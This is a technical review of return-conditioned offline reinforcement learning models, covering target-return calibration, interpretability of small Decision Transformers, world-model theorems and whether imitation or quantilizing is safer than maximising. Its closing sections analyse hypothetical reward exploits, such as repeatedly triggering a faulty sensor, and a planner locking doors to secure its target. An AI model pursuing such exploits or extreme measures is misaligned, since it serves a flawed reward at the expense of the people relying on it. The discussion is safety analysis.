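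Wang and colleagues' model averaged 82.6 across nine running, hopping and walking datasets, compared with 75.0 for Decision Transformer. Nearly half of the gain came from one hopping dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler change to Decision Transformer that hid all but the latest return token, and it averaged 75.3. Removing redundant returns therefore did little by itself, and the improvement depended on how the remaining return entered the network.

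*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), from the same group, explored an exception to the argument for redundancy. In tasks where a simulated hand uses a hammer or opens a door, a small change in state can cause a large jump in reward, so a sudden reward may signal an event that the states don't show clearly. For these tasks, the model worked best when it combined the states with the whole recent history of returns before the transformer processed them. Injecting only the current return, as in the earlier design, did not work well. With the most suitable variant for each task, the model's average score was 53.1, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer.

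Removing return tokens also shortens the sequence by a third, which reduces the compute needed to run the model. Neither paper reports results across a range of targets. The second used a fixed target of 7,200 for the hopping robot, more than twice an expert's return of about 3,234. Higher scores at that setting don't show how the robot would behave given a target of 1,000.

### Attention reserved for returns

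Tanaka and colleagues changed the network to make the achieved return match the requested return more closely. Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer puts returns in one sequence and states and actions in another, and connects the two sequences in two ways.

The first connection is an attention step in which each state or action token can attend only to return tokens, so its attention weights, which still sum to one, all go to returns. The network adds the result to that token with a learned scale. The second connection uses the return-to-go from the same time step to rescale and shift each state and action token throughout the network. The later design by Wang and colleagues is similar but does this only at the end.

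The new model reduced the average error by 44.6% on simulated robots and by 65.5% on Atari games compared with Decision Transformer. On the training-history data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5 for the ant and from 7.2 to 1.8 for HalfCheetah. The return-to-go now levelled off near zero during an episode, so the robot was adjusting its behaviour as it approached the requested total. Much of the average improvement on Atari came from Qbert, where the error fell from 184 to 41 on a scale on which all the targets lie between 0 and 100.

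Tanaka and colleagues removed one connection at a time and found that the step-by-step connection mattered more on the robots. The ant's error was 19% of Decision Transformer's with only the step-by-step connection, 42% with only the attention connection, and 15% with both. On Atari, the attention connection mattered at least as much, perhaps because rewards there come long after the actions that earned them.

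A better connection can't supply missing examples. On the half-trained HalfCheetah data, the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. The new model may also be fragile outside the data. When *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested it over the full range up to expert returns, its average error was 18.6, not far below Decision Transformer's 21.4. On the HalfCheetah training-history data, its error was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for Decision Transformer. Its best reported score on that dataset is 41, and a model that scored 41 for every target would have an error of only about 30, so the new model must have scored well below 41 for many of the high targets. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they prevented attention from skipping the return.

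### Why maximising value removes the lower settings

The previous section described methods that add a Q-function to make a sequence model perform better. Several of them use it during training to push the predicted action towards higher estimated value. One example is QT, whose loss for a state $s$, recorded action $a$ and target $R$ is

$$\lVert \pi(s,R) - a\rVert^2 - \eta\, Q\big(s,\pi(s,R)\big)$$

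The first term trains the model to choose the action that went with this return in the log. The second trains it to choose the action with the highest estimated value, which is the same for every $R$. The two terms conflict when the target is low. If the hospital robot receives a target of 2, the imitation term favours the corridor and the value term favours the courtyard. A large $\eta$ raises performance but makes behaviour more similar across target settings.

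In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, QT's best scores over nine datasets for running, hopping and walking robots add up to 809, compared with 685 for Decision Transformer, but its average error across the targets is also higher, at 34.2 compared with 21.4. On the mixed data for the walking robot, QT's error is 63.7. A model that always scored 112.6, QT's best result there, would have an error of about 69, so QT matches the targets only slightly better than a good policy that doesn't use them.

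Some methods, such as Reinformer, have a network predict the return-to-go instead of having a person choose it. Lin and colleagues describe this as more practical. It makes sense when the user only wants the highest return, but it rules out uses that need a particular return, such as a computer opponent that should be only slightly better than a beginner.

### Penalising the wrong order

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proposes a method called Q-ALIGN DT, which uses the Q-function to compare settings with each other. During training, the program takes a sequence, adds a random amount $\delta$ to all its return tokens and obtains a second predicted action. Let $a$ be the action for the original target and $a_\delta$ the action for the changed one. If the higher request produced the action with the lower estimated value, the loss increases by

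$$\lambda\,\big|Q(s,a_\delta) - Q(s,a)\big|$$

If the order is right, the penalty is zero and only the usual imitation loss applies. Unlike QT's value term, the penalty doesn't reward the model for a better action at a low setting. A version that also rewarded the model for widening the gap between correctly ordered actions made training unstable. The score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on the hopping robot and from 95.1 to 14.3 on the walking robot.

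The penalty applies only when a higher target leads to an action of lower value. A model that always returned twice the target would avoid it, and so would one that ignored the target, because its action would have the same value whatever the target. Calibration has to come from the imitation loss, which ties each target to the actions that preceded that return in the log.

The Q-function learns alongside the model, using actions that the model predicts for raised targets, so it comes to estimate the value of behaviour that is better than the average in the data. When the researchers kept the Q-function fixed after an initial training phase, the average error on the half-trained datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the added error was at low targets, where the robot often fell over in its first steps and earned almost no return.

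Over the nine datasets, Q-ALIGN DT had an average error of 9.0, less than half of Decision Transformer's 21.4. Part of the gain comes from a small filter added to the attention layers, but most of it comes from the penalty, according to tests of each change alone. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, the error fell from 19.8 to 1.2, so the model reached returns between those of the two recorded policies instead of jumping from one to the other.

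On the half-trained HalfCheetah data, the error was 12.4. The model's best score there was 65.3, and tracking requests perfectly up to that score, then levelling off, would give an error of about 11.8. Nearly all of the error could therefore come from requests the model could not meet. Copying this dataset gives a score of only 43, so the model was following its target well beyond what imitation alone achieves. As in the previous section, this improvement over imitation depends on a learned value function.

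At extremely high targets, the method maximises estimated value. No recorded trajectory has such a return, so the imitation loss has no examples and only the penalty applies. An action then avoids the penalty only if its estimated value is at least as high as that of every alternative in the data. The paper proves this for an ideal case in which the data contain every action in every state. The method therefore behaves much like QT at these targets, but users can still request lower returns.

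The hardest test was whether the target return could control the robot's speed. In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a robot that can produce any requested return should also be able to run at any requested speed. The researchers took models trained on the mixed data and tested them on a different task, in which the robot loses reward for deviating from a given speed between 0 and 3. They left the networks unchanged and adjusted only the target return.

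Finding the right target for each speed took trial runs, because the effort penalty depends on how the robot moves. The researchers tried 40 targets each for the lowest and highest speeds and kept the best. They set the targets for the speeds in between on a straight line connecting those two, so the test could succeed only if speed rose evenly with the target. They used the same procedure for every model.

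| Model | Average return on the speed task |
|---|---|
| Q-ALIGN DT | −142 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | −755 |
| Decision Transformer | −765 |
| QT | −825 |

An episode has 200 steps, so Q-ALIGN DT lost about 0.7 per step, including the penalty for effort. Decision Transformer lost 3.8 per step, which is more than the whole range of requested speeds and suggests that it usually ran far too fast. A model trained on the speed task itself, without demonstrations to guide it, scored −188. One that was also given a few steps of an expert's run scored −39.

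Q-ALIGN DT still scored −159 with only five trial targets at each end instead of 40. Its advantage was smaller at higher speeds, from 4 to 10, where it lost about 1.6 per step on average, compared with 2.2 for the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer and 2.5 for Decision Transformer. At speeds of 6, 7 and 8, at least one other model did better. In some runs, the robot also delayed earning part of the requested return until later in the episode, which satisfies a request for a total but not for a steady speed.

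## What the return input does inside the network

A network whose behaviour follows the requested return could be organised in either of two ways. The request might set a single internal goal, such as finishing with a return of 12, and the hospital robot would choose its route, steer and open doors to achieve it. Or the request might switch separate habits on and off, so that a low number makes the robot take a wrong turn at one junction and slow down at another, with no shared goal behind the two. Both networks would behave identically on trips like those in the log.

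Disabling parts of the network should show whether it holds a single goal or a set of separate habits. Disabling the part that holds a single goal should disturb everything that depends on the requested return, whereas disabling one habit should remove only one behaviour in one kind of situation. Finding that different parts do different jobs isn't enough, since a planner might also have one part that detects obstacles and another that detects the destination.

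### A gridworld with moving obstacles

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese looked for such evidence in a very small Decision Transformer. The agent moves around a walled grid by turning left, turning right or going forward, while obstacles move at random. Reaching a goal square in the corner earns up to 1, with less reward the longer it takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time earns 0.

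Bloom trained the networks on episodes that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent produced while it was learning, so the data contain both failures and successes. The most reliable network Bloom tried had one layer and took only the current observation and the return-to-go as input. It had two *attention heads*, which copy information from one token to another, followed by an *MLP*, a small network that processes each token separately. The network predicts the action from the observation's token, so the return can affect the action only through the attention heads. Bloom also removed some standard non-linear steps, which made it possible to split each action's score into contributions from the separate parts.

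The plot of achieved against requested return was an S-curve. Requests of −1, 0 and about 0.9 produced roughly those returns, but a request of 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8. The data contain no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones. Bloom thought that random obstacles also made it hard for the agent to arrive at the right time for a return of 0.3, which requires arriving late. A commenter objected that the effect of the obstacles should average out over many episodes. Bloom accepted that it might with unlimited data, and added that training probably penalizes arriving at the wrong time much less than succeeding when the network should fail.

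The behaviour at the three reliable settings was as follows.

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

An agent that wanted a return of −1 could simply drive into the nearest wall. This one kept avoiding walls, although it failed reliably by other means. A rough calculation by Bloom suggests why. The gridworld gives each type of object and each colour a code number, and the network received these numbers directly. The square straight ahead changes the preference for going forward over turning right by

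$$0.27 \times \text{object} - 0.742 \times \text{colour}$$

which comes to 0.27 for an empty square, −3.17 for a wall, 0.14 for an obstacle and 1.42 for the goal. Other squares contribute as well. These contributions come straight from the observation, before the return has had any influence, so they are the same for every request. By default, then, the network avoids walls and enters the goal, and a low request has to add something that keeps it out of the goal.

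### Removing one part at a time

Bloom used *ablation* to find where that addition happens. Ablation here means replacing a part's output with its average, so that the output no longer varies with the situation. Setting the output to zero gave similar results.

- Without head 0, the model entered the goal from above when asked for −1.
- Without head 1, it walked into obstacles when asked for 0.9.
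- Without the MLP, it approached the goal from the left when asked for −1.

Each head only suppressed moves. Head 0 did not push the agent into the goal when the requested return was high, and head 1 did not push it into obstacles when the requested return was low.

The best evidence for separate habits is that the network uses different parts to avoid the goal when approaching from above and from the left. Entering the goal from either side rules out a return of −1, so a network with a single internal goal of failing should not need different parts for different directions. The parts are not fully separate, because the MLP also amplifies what the heads do.

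Bloom worked out obstacle avoidance in the most detail. Head 1 divides its attention between the return token and the observation. The return token pushes the agent to go forward, more strongly when the requested return is higher. The head attends to the return when the square ahead is empty, and the agent moves on. An object in that square shifts attention to the observation, which weakens the push. Through this head, the observation also counts against going forward, especially for objects with high code numbers. The goal has a higher code number than an obstacle, and early versions of the model avoided both. Bloom fixed the goal avoidance by training the network more often on the last steps of episodes.

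Bloom describes what the network learned as a set of "trigrams", each linking a requested return and a feature of the observation to an action. For example, a high requested return and an obstacle ahead lead to a turn. The network also has broader tendencies that the trigrams don't explain, such as going round the grid clockwise.

Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The settings were chosen to make the model easy to interpret, and the method might have missed counterexamples. The goal was always in the same corner, which gave the network many ways to recognise it. But Bloom later reported mostly similar results with a better encoding of the objects.

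The task also favoured habits, because the network could often choose an action from what lay directly ahead. With only one layer and no memory, the network also had little capacity for planning. The study therefore shows that a network can follow requests at several levels without a central goal, but larger networks may work differently.

### A task that requires memory

Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023), used a three-layer model called MemoryDT that takes the last nine steps as input. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. The training data came from a single trained agent, which acted much more randomly than usual in two-thirds of the 24,000 episodes.

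The model went to the matching object when the requested return was 0.9 and to the other object when it was 0. Both settings used the same knowledge, because reliably choosing the wrong object requires remembering the first object just as well as choosing the right one does.

The model's competence still depended on the return requested. When it was off its usual route with a target return of 0, it spread its preferences over many actions, including some with no use in this task. This resembles the more random episodes in the data, as if the low target had selected the noisy version of the agent. In one arrangement of the objects, the model with a target of 0.9 did not clearly favour either direction, went back to look at the first object again and then succeeded. With a target of 0 in the same arrangement, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time. The network had enough information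 to tell the objects apart but did not use it when the target was high, so it fails the test of independence.

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), the second part of the project, examined how the network represents the first object. It found a direction in the network's internal values that separates keys from balls at several of the positions where the agent might see them. Changing the value along this direction often reversed the choice between left and right. Adding two false objects of the opposite type to the first observation had a similar effect, usually 80% to 90% as strong as swapping the real object. The network used this direction at both high and low requested returns, although in some arrangements the choice didn't reverse when it should have.

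This is closer to an agent with shared knowledge and a changeable goal than anything in the obstacle study. But a set of habits could also depend on a shared fact. For example, a key might lead to one turn when the requested return is high and the other turn when it is low. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* left the effect of the return to later work. It mentions unpublished results suggesting that the network sorts requested returns into discrete ranges, which would make the input more like a choice among several settings than a continuous control.

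The best hint of a central location for the return input's effect came from *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see which of them affect the output. Bloom compared runs with requested returns of 0 and 0.9. Copying values from the middle layer's MLP reproduced 87% of the difference in the model's choice, while copying values from the last layer's MLP reproduced none of it. Bloom found the last-layer result odd enough to suspect a mistake.

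### Larger models

Few researchers have taken this further for return-conditioned models. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that these models have fewer interpretability tools than language models do, and visualises attention. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) relates properties of Elastic Decision Transformer's internal representations to its performance. Tanaka and colleagues measured low attention to return tokens, which suggests that the return input has little influence in some models. Their measurement does not show what the input does in models where it has an influence.

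The closest evidence from a larger network is for a goal given in words. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations could recover a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans several steps long.

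But the model also sometimes fetched a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A habit of fetching keys would explain this, but the goal of reaching the square doesn't. The instructions explained what keys do, which may have encouraged this behaviour. A large model can evidently represent its goal and plan towards it while also following habits that don't serve it. Arghal and colleagues note that no established method exists for deciding which goals such a system has.

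### Forecasting success from inside the sequence

A model that has learned only habits may still depend on knowledge of how its environment works. Chen and colleagues tested for one kind of knowledge, the ability to predict returns, in Key-to-Door, where the agent has to pick up a key before it can earn a reward at a door. They trained Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions, and withheld the first return so that the model had to predict it. The predicted chance of success changed in response to events during the episode, and the model's attention was concentrated on steps near important events, such as picking up the key and reaching the door. They conclude that a transformer can be an accurate critic.

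This critic, like Trajectory Transformer's return forecast, estimates how well the recorded behaviour will do. Random actions succeed in 3.1% of episodes, so an accurate forecast at the start would be about 3%, far below Decision Transformer's success rate when the input return specifies success. The researchers trained the model to make these forecasts, which ordinary Decision Transformer isn't trained to do. They didn't test whether the forecasts influenced the model's actions.

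An ideal return-conditioned model must nevertheless contain some of the same information. Rearranging Bayes' rule for two actions $a$ and $a'$ gives

$$\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s,a')} = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)\,/\,\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s,g)\,/\,\beta(a' \mid s)}$$

In the hospital with the closed courtyard, a target of 11 raised the ramp's share of trips from 5% to 21% and lowered the corridor's from 95% to 79%. This multiplied the odds of taking the ramp rather than the corridor by about 5, which matches how much more likely a return of 11 was after the ramp in the log. Anyone who knows the staff's habits can therefore work out from the robot's choices how much more likely a return is after one action than another.

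But these facts are about scores rather than places. Suppose two doors in the depot lead to equally long corridors, and the staff drive the same way in both. If builders swapped the corridors, each return would be as likely as before after each choice of door. An ideal robot trained on a log recorded after the swap would make the same choices between the doors, whatever its target, so we could not tell from its choices which door leads where.

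### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Other kinds of request can reveal much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an approximate world model can be reconstructed from the choices of any agent that competently pursues a wide enough range of goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has several very different meanings. Richens and colleagues mean a predictor of the next state, as in a factored agent. That is more than the map of the present situation that the classifiers found in GPT-OSS-20B.

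The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a door in the hospital is unlocked 70% of the time, at random, and the robot receives this goal: either turn left first and then find the door unlocked on at most $r$ of ten tries, or turn right first and then find it unlocked on more than $r$. The robot can't influence the lock, so it should turn in the direction that matches the more likely outcome. A perfectly competent robot switches from right to left when $r$ reaches 7. This switching point gives an estimate of the probability that the door is unlocked, and repeating the procedure for other states and actions gives a complete world model.

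The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and observes everything relevant. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness. Finally, for every goal made up of at most $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in each estimated probability $P$ is then at most

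$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the hospital door, if $\delta$ is 0.1 and the robot can handle sequences of 101 steps, enough for 50 tries, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true probability. The proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on long sequences of goals. It gives no useful bound for goals with a single step, such as eventually reaching one place, so a robot that can reach any single destination may have a world model but is not guaranteed to. They also prove that an agent that only pursues goals for the very next state need not have one. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues argue that networks trained on mazes do contain a world model.

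In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the training data increased. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But these agents had an explicit world model built in, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, not that a network trained by imitation would form one.

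*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random and can't observe everything. Random choices make the estimates less accurate, and the proof for agents that make them requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

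Return-conditioned models still don't meet the theorem's conditions. The simulated running robots have continuous positions and speeds, and many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, so it can't return to earlier states. A bigger obstacle is that a target return can't express "find the door unlocked at most seven times" unless the reward happens to be a count of unlocked doors. The theorem also requires an agent that is good at bets on chance events, which is where return conditioning is least reliable.

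A model trained with these bets as labels instead of returns would be a better candidate. Suppose the drivers in its log turned left and right equally often, then tried the door ten times. For $r=7$, the bet on the left succeeds 62% of the time and the bet on the right 38%, so the ideal model would turn left 62% of the time. That percentage reveals how often the door is unlocked, though turning left that often isn't the best policy.

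Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. The agent may not plan with it, and the model need not be a separate part that someone could find or replace. An owner could still recover the model and give it to a planner with a different objective. But the theorem can't help show that a return input is a goal slot, because it assumes an agent that already pursues many goals competently on request.

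## What a return or goal input can express, and whether it is safer than maximising

A target return can specify only what the reward measures, so the hospital's night staff can't use it to keep the robot away from sleeping patients if the reward doesn't account for that. Related models accept a destination, a list of places to avoid or a written task. Conditioning on these inputs may also be safer than maximising reward, because a model that copies recorded behaviour might be less likely to find harmful ways of scoring well.

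### From a number to a forbidden area

If two trips have the same return, a target return can't be used to select one over the other. The choice depends on the staff's habits, as it did between the ramp and the corridor.

For the same reason, changing the target return doesn't correct an error in the reward. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers the arrival bonus when the robot touches the office door, even if it has left the parcel behind. Lowering the target from 15 to 12 changes how much of this reward the robot collects, but the reward still doesn't depend on the parcel. Researchers could control a running robot's speed through its target return because its reward was mostly for speed, but no target would have made it run quietly.

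Training on many rewards doesn't remove the limitation. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one network on 41 Atari games. The screen shows the network which game it is playing, and the target return sets only how well it should play.

An end state can distinguish between errands that have the same return. An eight-minute trip to the pharmacy and an eight-minute trip to the office both have a return of 12, but they end in different places. *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues, 2024) adds an object's desired and current positions to a simulated robot arm's state input. It keeps the return input but always sets it to 0, the best possible value. With a reward that showed only whether the arm had succeeded, the model pushed a cube to the requested place in 95.0% of attempts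 and picked up and placed an object in 97.8%, compared with 94.6% and 94.9% for behaviour cloning. The training data came from an expert, so there were few poor episodes for a return label to separate from good ones.

A goal state doesn't specify what happens on the way to it. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) describes a model that also lets the operator list regions to avoid. Each region is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for every number in the state. For example, the night staff could enter the ward's coordinates to mark it as a region to avoid. The model's prompt contains the boxes, the goal state and a flag, which is 1 if the trajectory stays out of every box and 0 if it enters one.

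The training data come from random actions, without any rewards. For each trajectory, the program treats the final state as the goal, places boxes at random, and sets the flag according to whether the trajectory entered one. It also copies the trajectory and redraws the boxes until the flag flips, so the same movements appear once as a success and once as a failure. This helps the model learn what the flag means. When the model is used, the flag is always set to 1.

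Li and Zitnik trained the model with boxes up to 0.16 wide and tested it on wider ones. They compared it with a method they retrained for each width.

| Width of the box | Time inside it, prompted model | Time inside it, best retrained method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% | 45.7% |

The prompted model handled unfamiliar boxes better than the rival method and still reached the goal in at least 97.8% of episodes. But the arm spent two-fifths of its time in a forbidden box, which hardly counts as obeying the prohibition. In a maze with seven regions to avoid, more than in training, the model spent 12.7% of its time inside them, compared with 14.5% for a method that had no explicit way to account for them.

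Li and Zitnik also tried a simulated network of 15 genes, in which the agent switches genes on or off to turn one type of cell into another. They told the model to avoid the intermediate state that it had visited most often. From one starting point, it found a longer route that avoided the state. From another, it still entered the state sometimes by chance, though less often than before. From a third, it passed through the state every time but spent fewer steps there.

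A written task can in principle express all of these requests and many others, but only as far as the training data connect the words with the right behaviour.

| Input | What the operator can change | What training has already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Target return | How much reward to obtain | What the reward counts |
| End state | Where the trajectory should end | How the model usually gets there |
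| Regions to avoid | Which states are off limits | Which features describe a state |
| Written task | Whatever the descriptions in the data distinguish | What behaviour went with each description |

### Three ways to choose the return

A person or a rule must choose the return that the model takes as input. The alignment researcher Sam Marks compared three rules in 2022: requesting a fixed level of reward, requesting a return in some top percentile of those already observed, and drawing returns at random with a bias towards high ones proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$.

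Suppose that a log contains three kinds of trajectory. Ordinary work earns a reward of 1, good work earns 2, and an exploit, such as triggering the faulty door sensor repeatedly, earns 10. For an ideal model in a deterministic environment, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Ordinary work | Good work | Exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the log | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.18 |
| Request exactly 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
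| Request the top tenth | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.80 |
| Weight by exp(reward) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 98.6% | 9.88 |

The figure of 98.6% comes from multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward:

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{10}}{0.90\,e^{1} + 0.09\,e^{2} + 0.01\,e^{10}} \approx \frac{220.3}{223.4}$$

Requesting a return of exactly 2 looks safest only because the operator knows that honest work earns 2. An operator who sees a 10 in the log and asks for it gets the exploit every time. If the exploit had also earned 2, a request for 2 would have produced it one time in ten. Requesting a fixed return therefore protects only against exploits that earn a different return.

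A *quantilizer* is an agent that draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. With $q = 1$, it imitates the distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it picks the best option that has any chance of occurring under it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

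A quantilizer can make any trajectory at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the data. For any harm $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[c]$$

The operator doesn't need to identify or measure the harm. If one recorded trip in a million injures someone, a top-tenth quantilizer will injure someone on at most one trip in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from. For a return-conditioned model, the only candidate is the log.

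The threshold has to be set once per trajectory. If the robot recalculated the top tenth at each of ten junctions, the limit of 10 could grow to $10^{10}$.

Requesting an exact return has a similar guarantee, since conditioning can multiply a probability by at most one over the success rate. For the request of 2, that limit is about 11. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes conditioning on a chosen reward level as using Decision Transformer as a quantilizer. Both guarantees are weakest for the rarest returns.

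Lee and colleagues chose exponential weighting, in a milder form than in the table. Their network sees the screen, predicts how likely each return is, and draws one with probability proportional to

$$P(R)\,\exp\left(10\cdot\frac{R + 20}{120}\right)$$

where −20 and 100 are the lowest and highest returns on its scale. It then predicts an action that goes with that return, and repeats the procedure at the next step. An extra point of return multiplies the odds by about 1.09 rather than by $e$. In the example, this would select the exploit only 2.1% of the time. But if the exploit earned 100 instead of 10, the same rule would select it 97% of the time.

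With this rule, the model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 101% for the data it learned from. It beat a cloned model without a return input in 31 of the 41 games. These results come from a single training run of the largest model. Drawing 128 returns and keeping the highest worked about as well. In the example, 128 draws at the recorded frequencies would include the exploit 72% of the time.

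### Why exponential weighting is a form of maximising

Weighting by $\exp(\text{reward})$ gives the same policy as maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, which is a standard method for training language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the connection for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for agents' whole trajectories.

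Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under the original behaviour and $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the new policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi(\tau) - \log p(\tau)]$, measures how far the new behaviour has moved. Training with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)$$

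Now define the exponentially weighted policy, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(\tau) = \lambda\left[\log \pi^*(\tau) - \log p(\tau) + \log Z\right]$. When this replaces $R$ in the objective, the terms in $\log p$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

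The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser.

The penalty may restrain the agent very little, as the example shows. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent that always uses the exploit incurs a penalty of $\log 100$, or 4.6, because the exploit made up one-hundredth of the log. It still scores 10 − 4.6 = 5.4, far more than the 1.18 from copying the log. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a behaviour's rarity, so it would be 13.8 for an exploit that occurred once in a million trajectories. The weighted policy would then choose the exploit less than 1% of the time if it were worth 10, but about 99% of the time if it were worth 20. A stronger penalty helps, though with $\lambda = 2$ the original exploit would still account for 46% of trajectories.

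Without a penalty, all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues value the penalty mainly because it prevents this collapse and preserves the variety of a language model's writing. They acknowledge that it doesn't fix the reward, which usually comes from a model of human preferences that a trained system can exploit. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which an explicit penalty let a model score higher on the imperfect reward at the same KL divergence, but not on the true reward.

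Marks asked whether an agent could follow the exponentially weighted policy one action at a time without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues' procedure does this if the environment is deterministic and the network fits its data perfectly. Drawing a weighted return and then a matching action gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[e^{R/\lambda} \mid s,a]}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[e^{R/\lambda} \mid s]}$$

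where $R$ is the return-to-go and $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Multiplying these probabilities over a trajectory makes the expectations cancel, as in the earlier proof about exact returns, and leaves $\pi^*$. Their setting corresponds to $\lambda = 12$. If chance affects the outcome, the weighting also favours luck, as in control as inference.

The equivalence also shows how to choose a reward that makes maximising with a penalty the same as ordinary conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having people estimate the probability that an output has some desired property, and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the weighted policy is the original behaviour conditioned on the property. This reward cannot exceed zero, so an exploit's reward can't grow without limit. If the three kinds of work had the property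 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the exploit's share would be 8.5%. This conditioning stays within the chi-squared limit described earlier.

### The argument that imitation is safer

Marks expected agents built by imitation to be safer than agents that search for reward, and presented the argument as a sketch worth testing. It has three steps:

1. The people who produced the data behaved acceptably, including in ways that the reward doesn't measure.
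2. A well-trained model imitates that behaviour, and a request for high reward only changes how often it imitates each kind.
3. Harmful behaviour that is rare or absent in the data will therefore remain rare, even if it would earn a high reward.

Marks gives the example of a log in which nobody ever knocks over a vase. A maximiser will break vases if doing so saves time and the reward includes no penalty for it, whereas an imitator has no examples of breaking one. In the same way, the hospital's robot would slow down near the ward if every driver in the log did. This reliance on the staff's habits makes the target less useful as a way to set goals, but it also makes the robot safer. Offline training also avoids accidents during learning.

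The argument holds for imitators, but not for every system given a modest target. An imitator given a target return of 12 does what drivers did on trips that returned 12. A planner that optimises for a return of exactly 12 could take extreme measures to make sure of it, such as locking the corridor doors so that nobody gets in its way.

The first step limits the argument to tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if not very well. Marks thought this would cover running a kitchen or a company, but was less sure about managing a power grid. The argument also fails if the log already contains exploits, as in the example with three kinds of trajectory. The request can then make an exploit much more common, and even an operator who avoids exponential weighting has to know which returns were earned without exploits.

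The second step is doubtful when a model receives unfamiliar inputs. Marks replied that image generators given gibberish still produced normal-looking pictures, and that GPT-3 given nonsense tried to continue it in a normal way. Marks considered this weak evidence that a model might behave predictably in a new situation even when it doesn't behave competently. Experiments with very high target returns gave mixed results on this. Some models continued to behave as they had at their best recorded returns, while the performance of others collapsed.

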